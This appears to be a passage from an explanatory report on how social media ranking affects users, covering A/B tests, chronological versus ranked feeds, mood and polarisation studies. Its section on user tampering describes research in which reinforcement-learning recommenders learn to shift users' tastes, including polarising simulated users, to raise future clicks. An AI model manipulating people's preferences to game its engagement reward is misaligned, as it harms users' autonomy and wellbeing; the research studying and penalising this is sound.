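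Mike Krieger, Instagram's co-founder and chief technology officer, denied within days that Instagram strategically withholds likes. In posts that Capital FM reproduced, he wrote that counts can lag while copies of the data on different servers catch up, but that the app shows the latest figure it has once the user opens it.

Some outside experts also found the claim implausible. An answer in Dundon's forum thread quotes Gil Eyal, head of a company that analyses influencers' audiences, who thought it impossible for an app with so many users. That is a weak argument, because large platforms routinely show different users different things. A better reason for doubt is that the claim is easy to test. A photo's owner and another person can look at it from their own accounts at the same moment. If the owner regularly saw fewer likes, and only when they had been neglecting the app, that would support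 Mayberry's claim. A gap that came and went at random would fit Krieger's explanation.

Even if the story were true, hiding likes would manipulate users through notifications and counts, without changing the order of anyone's feed. There is stronger evidence for a related practice that doesn't require hiding likes: apps choose when to notify people. Krieger said that Instagram tries to balance sending notifications promptly against sending too many. The Kentucky Attorney General quotes an internal TikTok guide that says the goal of notifications is to get users to "open the App more and stay longer."

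The suspicion persists partly because likes can fall for reasons that users can't see. In 2025 people began complaining of a "like recession" on Instagram, and The Daily Dot's *100 likes is the new 1000* suggests that changes in both users' behaviour and the ranking may be responsible. If the feed shows a photo to half as many people, the photo will tend to get about half as many likes, even though the count is accurate.

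## Ranking systems that learn to change what users want

A ranking system can come to influence people without anyone deciding that it should, unlike the multiplier someone at Twitter wrote for Elon Musk's posts or the view targets TikTok staff entered for heated videos. If the system learns from what users do over weeks, and the items it shows affect what they click later, training can favour recommendations that raise future engagement by changing users' preferences or habits. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

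### Short and long horizons

Most of the concern is about reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. At each step the software observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe how this applies to a media feed: the state is a record of recent recommendations and the user's responses, the action is the next item or batch of items, and the reward is typically a click or a like. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and favours policies that collect more total reward.

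The horizon is how far into the future that total reaches. Designers often set it with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the next item, r₂ the reward from the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next click counts, and researchers call such a ranker myopic. The scoring formulas that add up predicted likes and replies are myopic, because they cover only reactions to the post itself. If γ is 0.999, a click 30 items from now counts 97 percent as much as a click now. A ranker that maximises engagement over months needs a γ very close to 1, since a heavy user sees thousands of items in that time.

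Whether a ranker changes a user's taste can depend on how far ahead it optimises. In an invented example, a user clicks on 50 percent of items about topic A and 40 percent of items about topic B, but after seeing 20 items about B, the user comes to like the topic and clicks on 70 percent of them. A myopic ranker, which maximises only the chance of the next click, always shows A and gets 50 clicks over 100 items. Showing only B yields 8 clicks from the first 20 items and 56 from the other 80, for a total of 64. A ranker that maximises total clicks therefore shifts the user's taste towards B.

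Compared with showing A, showing B loses only two clicks in total over the first 20 items and gains a fifth of a click on each later item, so the ranker breaks even after 30 items. Over a shorter horizon, showing B yields fewer clicks. If the feed never ends, showing B yields more discounted clicks whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.947.

Because the reward counts only clicks, these sums are the same whether B is jazz or conspiracy theories, and whether the user ends up grateful or regretful.

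Training won't necessarily find the better policy. A ranker that shows B five times gets about two clicks, where A would have brought two or three, and may then stop showing B. To find the better policy, it has to keep showing B to some user and connect the later clicks with the earlier items, which is hard with one user and much easier with millions. A myopic ranker can also arrive at this policy by accident. If a big news story fills the feed with B for a day, B's click rate will afterwards be 70 percent and the ranker will keep showing it, having changed the user's taste without any incentive to do so.

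### Incentives that appear when the training changes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that keeping a ranker myopic can fail as a safeguard. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, either by altering what its users like or by altering which people use it. In the paper, an incentive is hidden if some behaviour would improve the system's performance but the system doesn't learn it. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even when the measure of success stays the same.

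The researchers tested this with a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. A program trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and programs with ordinary training almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the programs often cooperated, although each was still learning from the current round alone. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, produced cooperation without the selection step. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, because its past moves were correlated with its present ones.

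Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. The recommender's task was to predict clicks. With 20 recommenders and regular selection for accuracy, predictions improved faster than without selection, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, so the incentive didn't affect less accurate ones.

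The researchers found that selection increased the drift, though they stress that they built the drift itself into the simulation. The result matters for real platforms because many already select in a similar way. A company that tests different engagement weights and keeps those that retain more users is selecting on a long horizon, even if the ranker itself is myopic. However, choosing between two sets of weights applies much weaker selection pressure than repeatedly copying whole models, so the effect could be far smaller on real platforms.

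The paper also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it can't benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly restored the intended behaviour in the games but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### A simulated feed that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied systems designed with a long horizon. Their causal diagram of a typical feed has a path from recommendations to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. They call user tampering learnable when changing opinions along this path would raise the expected reward. A system exploits this opportunity only if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

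To see whether a system would exploit it, they simulated five users who each see 30 political posts from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other post. Each right-wing post this user sees tends to raise their chance of clicking on later left-wing posts, up to a maximum of 75 percent. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way. This effect is a simplified version of a research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

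The trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of a left-wing user's session to identify the user's side. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. The arithmetic is like that of topics A and B. Suppose ten right-wing posts are enough to reach the ceiling. They get about one click, and the next 20 posts, all left-wing, get 15, for a total of about 16. Showing 30 left-wing posts instead would get 12.

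The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users and used the same strategies on new users who were not part of its training. It did not use them on the centrist user, and mainly showed that user centrist posts, because nothing it did could change the user's clicks.

The tampering got a similar number of clicks to a crude rule that shows random posts for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. Even so, repeated training runs converged on the polarising policy. The researchers had deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually. Industrial systems use neural networks, which have no such guarantee and may settle on a harmless policy or something else entirely.

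### Measuring and penalising shifts in taste

A company that wanted to avoid such shifts would have to predict them before launching a new ranker. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose training a model of users on past records and testing the new ranker on that model. They also needed a way to tell bad shifts from ordinary ones. Engagement can't distinguish them, because a system that completely overwrote someone's tastes would still score well as long as the person stayed engaged.

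Their solution is to score the items a user picks in three ways: by the user's current tastes, by the user's initial tastes, and by the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. This random recommender stands in for natural change. The table gives the scores in their simulation.

| Ranker | By current tastes (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
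|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker earned 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one by showing items that users would have found worthless by their original tastes. The myopic ranker shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding the other two scores to the training target produced a ranker that kept users' tastes much closer to what they would have been otherwise. This also worked when the researchers trained the ranker on their learned model of users and tested it on the actual simulated users.

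Engagement falls by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that the paper calls slight but few companies would accept. The penalised ranker's high scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, since it was trained on those scores. They show that a ranker can avoid the shifts the penalty describes, but users may welcome some of those shifts.

The simulated users adjust their tastes towards what they expect the feed to offer, following a model from economics. They behave more predictably with some tastes than with others, which gives a ranker an incentive to shift their tastes towards the more predictable ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on this incentive, and that real settings may differ.

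In *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mondragón Briseño (2024) measured how much readers' preferences shift when a recommender's hidden aim comes from its designer instead of from training. The study simulated 150 readers, based on records from the book site Goodreads, over 500 days. Readers' preferences changed by 9.79 percent when the system secretly put thrillers first and by 2.58 percent when it had no hidden priority, so about a quarter of the shift would have happened anyway. The change fell to 4.01 percent when half the readers knew about the priority, and it was 3.64 percent when readers were also influenced by people they followed. The simulation updates a reader's preferences after every book, so it measures what people read more than what they want.

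### Longer horizons in working systems

Reinforcement learning appeals to companies because rankers that optimise for the next click tend to become repetitive. *RecoMind* (2025) uses it to improve whole sessions, but warns that moving an existing industrial system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky.

Return visits are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so engineers at Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, looked for behaviour during a session that predicts them (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). They studied people who had used the app on at most one day a week and found that about 4 percent went on to use it at least three days a week for the next two weeks. People who saved images or followed chains of related images were more likely to make this change, and people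 who skimmed many topics were less likely to.

Pinterest now rewards its rankers for recommendations that lead to such behaviour later in the session. It also gives double weight in training to examples where someone engages with an image unlike anything in their established interests. In a live test lasting several weeks, this raised saves on the home feed by 0.42 percent and time spent by 0.15 percent. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18 percent.

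Pinterest is therefore deliberately widening what people engage with, partly because it expects them to come back more. This falls well short of the simulated tampering, because the rewards cover only the session or the day, and a ranker that gets credit for fewer than 30 items would gain nothing from teaching a user to like topic B. Many users may enjoy the wider choice, but Wang and colleagues report only what people did, not whether they liked the change.

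One of the engineers' tests shows how an average can hide harm to the company's own aims. They added a penalty for images that people opened and left within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were engaging less and coming back less often. The engineers fixed this by shortening the cut-off to half a second for those users.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

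In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed an experiment by one of China's largest short-video apps that was meant to reduce use. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app ran a campaign of friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The company presented the campaign as social responsibility and also used it to study its recommender.

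The app randomly assigned 10 percent of users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed amount to the ranking scores of the reminder clips for these users, stopping once one clip had appeared in a user's feed. The boost therefore changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app served an average user each day. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with a control group of 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2 percent of the control group.

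During the campaign week, the campaign group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 percent more time overall. After the boost ended, total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week. As expected, users who never opened the app at night showed no effect.

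Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to what the recommender learned. In their account, it had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders forced it to show them more, users responded, and the recommender updated its estimates of their tastes. Their main evidence is that the categories that gained the most after the campaign were those that celebrity fans had also tended to see before it. Games, for example, rose from 3.92 percent of recommendations to roughly 4.07 percent, while the shares for books and cars fell.

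The researchers considered whether the clips had simply worked as advertisements for celebrities. Users became more likely to watch what the app recommended, but the increase was spread across categories and did not follow the celebrity pattern that the researchers would expect from advertising. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change. The researchers also argue that a novelty effect would have worn off sooner.

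This is good evidence that the campaign increased use, because the app assigned users at random. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, since the researchers could not see how the recommender represented each user. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.58 percent in the eight weeks after the campaign, much less than games, which is odd if the system had detected a liking for celebrities. The researchers report that the share of celebrity videos rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate number, consistent with their theory, but those differences are not statistically significant.

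A change in users' habits could explain some of these results. The campaign group watched more at night, and people may prefer different videos at 2 a.m. than at noon, so the group's feeds may have contained more games partly because of when they were watching. A second experiment is also needed because the estimated effect is so large. Among people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, the estimates imply that night use almost doubled after a single short clip.

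Even if the researchers are right about the mechanism, the recommender found a taste users already had, whereas user tampering means creating one. The experiment still shows how a company can get people to use its platform for longer without choosing to. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to uncover hidden preferences, but note that this conflicts with the aim of helping people sleep.

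### What would count as evidence of tampering

All the simulations of tampering have the same weakness, which is that they assume from the start that a feed can change users. Real people may be more stubborn. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting. In that model, recommendations eventually stop affecting such users' opinions directly. This model also relies on invented users, so it can't settle how people behave, but it shows how much the results depend on what a simulation assumes about them.

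The simulations still help show what tampering requires. Users have to be changeable, the change has to bring more engagement, and the training or selection has to count engagement far enough into the future to reward the tampering. When one of these conditions was missing, as with the centrist who couldn't be polarised, the tampering disappeared. There is little direct evidence on whether all three hold on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often undesirable shifts in preferences happen in practice.

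Neither growing engagement nor a change in what someone watches proves tampering, because the recommender may just be learning the person's tastes. In a convincing test, following the stricter definition from Kasirzadeh and Evans, the company would randomly assign users to two rankers. The first would have the usual long-horizon reward. The second would have a reward based on a fixed model of each user's tastes at the start, so changing those tastes would not increase it. The company would then look for items that only the first ranker shows.

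The items that would reveal most about whether a ranker is changing users' preferences are those that get fewer clicks at first. In the toy case, the ranker loses two clicks over the first 20 items and recovers them only because the user changes. If a ranker kept showing such items, mainly to users whose preferences were easy to change, it would be hard to explain this as merely learning what people like. The ranker might still be exploring, so the pattern would have to continue after it had plenty of data on similar users.

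The company would then have to check that the people had changed, not just their feeds. It could give both groups the same feed for a few weeks and see whether they still chose differently. It could also ask them, before and after, what they wanted to see. The sleep-reminder experiment assigned users randomly and followed them for two months, but each user's feed kept learning. Their later viewing therefore can't show whether the campaign changed the users or only what the recommender had learned about them.

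## What experiments show about ranking, time spent and user satisfaction

Large platforms already run randomised comparisons (A/B tests) like the one that would expose tampering, but they use them to find out whether a new ranking improves the company's figures. Outside researchers have run their own experiments, and some internal results have leaked or appeared in papers. The evidence covers time spent, satisfaction, mood and political attitudes. A ranking can raise one of these while lowering another, so readers can't infer much about the other three from a finding about time spent.

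### How a company tests a new ranking

To test whether giving watch time more weight would make people use an app more, a team can randomly assign users to two groups. Software typically does this by hashing each account's ID number, which keeps the account in the same group on every visit. Group A keeps the old weight and group B gets the new one. Because assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average, and any later difference between them comes from the new weight or from chance.

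The team chooses in advance which measures will decide the outcome. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists, most of them from large platforms. It reports that a launch test typically runs for one or two weeks and compares measures such as clicks, posts viewed and the quality of those posts. If group B does better, the company gives everyone the new weight. It may also keep a "holdout" group on the old version for six to twelve months to measure the combined effect of a series of launches.

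Companies rarely tell users that a test is running or which version they have. Game companies run similar tests, as Activision did with its matchmaking.

Experiments need very large groups to detect small differences in retention. In the earlier example with a million users in each group, retention differed by 0.4 percentage points. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 points between groups of that size, so the company can trust the result. With 10,000 users in each group, the typical chance gap would be 0.7 points, so a difference of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Few outside researchers can recruit even 10,000 people, so they can miss effects that would persuade a company to launch a change.

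Even the companies struggle to find the weights that keep the most people coming back. A ranking formula can have hundreds of terms, and Cunningham and colleagues explain that testing them properly would take many large, long experiments, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Estimates from existing records are more precise, but they can confuse correlation with cause. People who comment a lot may return more often because they are already keen users, so showing everyone else more posts that attract comments might not make them return more often.

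### Time spent on ranked and time-ordered feeds

The simplest way to measure what ranking does for a platform is to remove it for some users. Several platforms told the workshop that they had kept some people on a roughly time-ordered feed in long-running experiments. Those people spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay, and the effects lasted for months or years. The public results that Cunningham and colleagues collected vary a good deal in size:

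| Platform | Length of test | Effect of a roughly time-ordered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3 percent less time, still falling at the end |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20 percent less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10 percent less time |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | 38 percent fewer posts viewed per day |

The 2020 results come from an experiment that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the US election (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). They recruited around 40,000 volunteers with invitations in the two apps' feeds. From late September to late December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ordinary ranking. Other researchers have since accused Facebook of altering its ordinary ranking during the study.

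A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the fall in time spent at around half, which is far too high. The mistake probably comes from the paper's comparison with the average American user. People with the ordinary feed spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average user, and people with the time-ordered feed spent 37 percent more. The second figure is about half the first, but 1.37 times the average is only 21 percent less than 1.73 times the average.

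Facebook's two results probably differ largely because the tests ran for different lengths of time, since use was still declining when the ten-day test ended. The 2020 volunteers were also unusually heavy users, who may have had more time to cut. Twitter's 38 percent fall is in posts viewed, not minutes spent.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the engagement weights. The ordinary feeds also had quality penalties and rules for variety, among other things, and the time-ordered feeds usually kept some filters. The results therefore measure how much a whole ranking system increases use, and most of that increase may come from sparing people dull posts. They can't show how much any undisclosed boost contributes.

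Researchers have also tested X without the company's help. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 4,965 active American users, recruited through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the ranked "For you" feed or the time-ordered "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the time-ordered feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

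Among people who started with a time-ordered feed, 82 percent of those moved to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who kept the time-ordered feed. Switching the ranking on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another). Switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, a drop that could be due to chance. The two effects may be the same size, because an effect of about 0.1 SD in each direction would fit both results given their margins of error.

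This is weaker evidence of longer use than Meta's, partly because it relies on self-reported habits. X's platform, users and ranking were also different, and participants could ignore their instructions, although about 85 percent said they had mostly followed them.

A time-ordered feed may not reduce activity in every period. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if everyone had one. Estimated retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average but rose in about a third of the months. The model shows users only accounts they have already retweeted, so its time-ordered feed spreads their attention more evenly over familiar accounts, whereas a real feed also shows them new ones.

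### Why engagement ranking brings people back

Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that platforms treat engagement mainly as a means to retention. Teams often have targets for clicks or comments because those are easy to measure in a short test, but company leaders would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users. Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking typically raises the number of daily users by 1 to 9 percent and time spent by at least 10 percent.

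Part of the explanation is that a post similar to those people reacted to before is more likely to interest them than one chosen by date. A comment on a photo also gives the person who posted it a reason to come back, so a platform may accept slightly lower retention among the viewers in a test in exchange for more comments.

A click measures immediate appeal, which can be a poor guide to whether a post is good. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful apples that have no taste. The problem gets worse when some publishers are dishonest. They can use the most tempting headline whether or not it is true, while honest publishers are limited to true ones, so the headlines that get the most clicks are disproportionately false. Readers learn to be sceptical but can't always tell which headlines are false.

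Companies therefore add quality signals to the ranking score. These are ratings of the post itself, such as whether its headline withholds information or its link leads to a page stuffed with advertisements. Cunningham gives a formula for how much weight they deserve if the goal is retention:

R = [(a − bc)E + (b − ac)Q] / (1 − c²)

R is the post's expected contribution to retention, E its predicted engagement and Q its quality, each measured relative to the average post. The correlation between engagement and retention is a, between quality and retention b, and between engagement and quality c. The formula assumes that these properties follow a bell curve.

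With invented values of 0.3 for a, 0.1 for b and −0.3 for c, the equation becomes R = 0.36E + 0.21Q. Suppose a misleading headline has an E of 2 and a Q of −2, and a solid article has 1 for both. Ranking by engagement alone puts the headline first. Ranking by R puts the article first, with a score of 0.57 against 0.31 for the headline. Even a company that cared only about retention, not truth, would therefore demote the misleading headline.

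Two internal experiments fit this account, and in both, the effect seen in the first few weeks later reversed. YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or too tabloid-like. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5 percent less, but by three months their viewing had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook instead removed many quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users. A month later, those users were viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

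A company that judged each change by a two-week test would have cancelled YouTube's improvement and adopted Facebook's cuts. Its feed would get steadily trashier without anyone intending to exploit users, and the company would eventually lose some of them.

Longer tests don't solve every problem. Cunningham distinguishes poor-quality content from what companies call sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and extremely partisan politics. Sensitive content often raises both engagement and retention, so a platform that reduces it can lose users even in the long run. Companies reduce it anyway, some out of principle and some because advertisers, regulators, app stores and journalists dislike it.

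Companies are also reluctant to be seen judging political posts. According to Cunningham, they often demote a pattern common in sensitive content, such as a certain type of sharing, and justify the change by citing users' preferences. A company can therefore hide its reasons even for a change that reduces time spent on the app, so an investigator who finds a poorly explained penalty can't assume it was meant to keep people there.

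### Whether people want what the ranking shows them

A post's position in a feed affects engagement even when it doesn't change people's opinion of the post. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people looked at versions of Reddit's popular-posts feed in which the same post appeared at different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40 percent. If one person in five engaged with a post at the top, roughly one in eight would engage with it lower down. The move did not change how relevant, trustworthy or good people judged the post to be, and they seldom mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

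A post will get more clicks if the platform moves it up, but those clicks are weak evidence that users wanted it there, so researchers who want to know have to ask the users.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, while covering the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They then showed the person all the tweets in random order and asked about each one, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

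Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, they liked the ranked selection less, by 0.18 SD. Both differences are small. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend much more time on the site, even though people said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from each person's roughly 20 tweets, with the ones they had said they wanted at the top. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between parties than the engagement ranking. Hostility fell mostly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

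The experiment's pool of tweets was narrow because Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They judged single tweets, and those judgments may not capture how they would feel about an evening spent reading tweets.

Satisfaction can mean several things. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was less well spent with these recommendations, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A survey that asked "did you enjoy this?" would therefore favour a different ranking from one that asked "was this worth your time?"

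Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they used surveys about individual posts. Few people answer these surveys, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers, and one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers. Even so, Cunningham writes that asking Facebook users whether they would like to see more posts like the one in front of them apparently improved both retention and quality. Platforms need to choose the questions carefully, because people often describe misinformation as "informative".

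### The August 2026 study of X and users' values

Researchers can also compare a feed with what people say matters to them in life. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Each person rated the importance of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A browser extension collected posts from their "For you" feed and from the accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

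The accounts people chose to follow broadly matched their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking selected from those accounts were negatively correlated with those values (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The researchers suggest that replies are responsible. The posts people liked or reposted usually fitted their values, but the posts Democrats replied to tended slightly to conflict with theirs. Replies were only 6.8 percent of the interactions, but X's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a like. Someone who keeps arguing with posts they hate could therefore be shown more and more of them.

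That loop is plausible but unproven. The study compared existing feeds without changing anyone's ranking, and Epstein described it as observational in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026). The evidence about replies is also thin. The researchers had 961 labelled interactions from 149 people, and if 6.8 percent were replies, the explanation rests on about 65 replies. Alternatively, X may simply have had more right-wing posts for the ranking to promote.

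Epstein and colleagues measured conflict with people's values, not anger, so their data don't fully support headlines about "ragebait". A post can conflict with someone's values and leave them bored or amused. The study also doesn't contradict Milli and colleagues' finding that people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, because a user who rates caring as their most important value may still want to see jokes about a rival football team.

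The loop, if it exists, has probably weakened. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reports that Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, said the platform had since cut recommendations of enraging posts by an order of magnitude. X has published no figures to confirm this.

### Mood

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the best-known experiment on mood, which is also the clearest documented case of a company secretly changing feeds to study its users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people, who had agreed only to the site's general terms.

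In one part of the experiment, Facebook showed users fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and in the other it showed fewer that contained negative words. Each time the feed loaded, an affected post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in what users wrote.

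People who saw fewer positive posts wrote one fewer positive word in every thousand (a drop of 0.1 percentage points) and slightly more negative words. When Facebook removed negative posts instead, negative words fell by 0.07 percentage points and positive words rose by 0.06. These shifts were tiny, and only an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people could have detected them.

Word counts are an imperfect measure of mood. People may copy the tone of what they read without feeling any different, and a word-counting program can misclassify "not happy" as positive. In the study, people who saw fewer emotional posts of either kind went on to write slightly less. Kramer later said Facebook had worried that friends' negativity might drive people away. The researchers did not report whether the changes affected time spent.

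Milli and colleagues found larger effects by asking people directly. People felt 0.27 SD angrier after reading tweets from Twitter's ranked feed than after reading the newest tweets, and also slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had correctly predicted more happiness but had also expected less anger, reasoning that a company testing for retention would end up with a feed that made people feel good. Anger was especially common in the political tweets that the ranking selected. It appeared in 62 percent of them, compared with 52 percent of the political tweets in the time-ordered feed.

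Gauthier and colleagues asked X users about their satisfaction with life and found no significant change after seven weeks. This is compatible with the rise in anger found by Milli and colleagues, who measured reactions within moments of reading a tweet. Such annoyance may pass within hours. The effect of seven weeks of slightly more annoyance on life satisfaction could also be too small to detect in a few thousand people.

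### Political attitudes

Guess and colleagues found that three months of time-ordered feeds had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Any effect was probably smaller than about 0.06 standard deviations. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent in people's feeds, because ordering by time removed the penalties on low-quality posts along with the engagement weights.

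On X, Gauthier and colleagues found political effects only when they switched the ranking on. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalties and affective polarisation did not change. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological feed had no effect on their views, even though that part of the study had about three times as many participants.

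The researchers' explanation is that ranking has a lasting effect on whom people follow. X's ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists and far fewer from news organisations, and some people who were new to it began to follow conservative accounts. At the end, about 12 percent of these newcomers followed such accounts, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed. Someone who then returns to a time-ordered feed will still see posts from those accounts. People who have used the ranked feed for years have already made such choices, and switching it off does not undo them.

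This would explain why the two studies seem to disagree, since Meta's experiment only switched the ranking off. The platforms and years also differ, and people who had chosen time order on X may have been unusual in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The lasting change in whom people follow resembles the changes in habits that user tampering requires, but the experiment doesn't show that X's system promoted those accounts because following them would raise later engagement.

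Moving only the hostile posts has a different effect from replacing the whole feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer among people whose feeds had these posts moved down, and about two points colder among those whose feeds had them moved up.

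Switching to time order removes some hostile posts, adds others and changes the rest of the feed, so the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how hostile posts were ranked on X. Milli and colleagues note that moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. That suggests X could have had a friendlier feed without losing many likes or shares, though these do not measure time spent.

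All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users and left everyone else's the same, so they can't detect effects that arise when ranking changes how people write. For example, the European parties that told Facebook they had turned more negative posted the same messages to everyone, so those messages would have appeared in the time-ordered feeds as well as the ranked ones.

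## Detecting ranking changes from outside the platform

A user who suspects that an app has rearranged their feed can't compare it with the feed they would have seen at that moment without the adjustment. The company could produce that feed by ranking the same candidates again with the adjustment switched off. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, explain that outsiders can't query the system again with one input altered, so they have to watch what happens to live accounts. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), the same experiment can never run twice, because the first run becomes part of the history that the system learns from.

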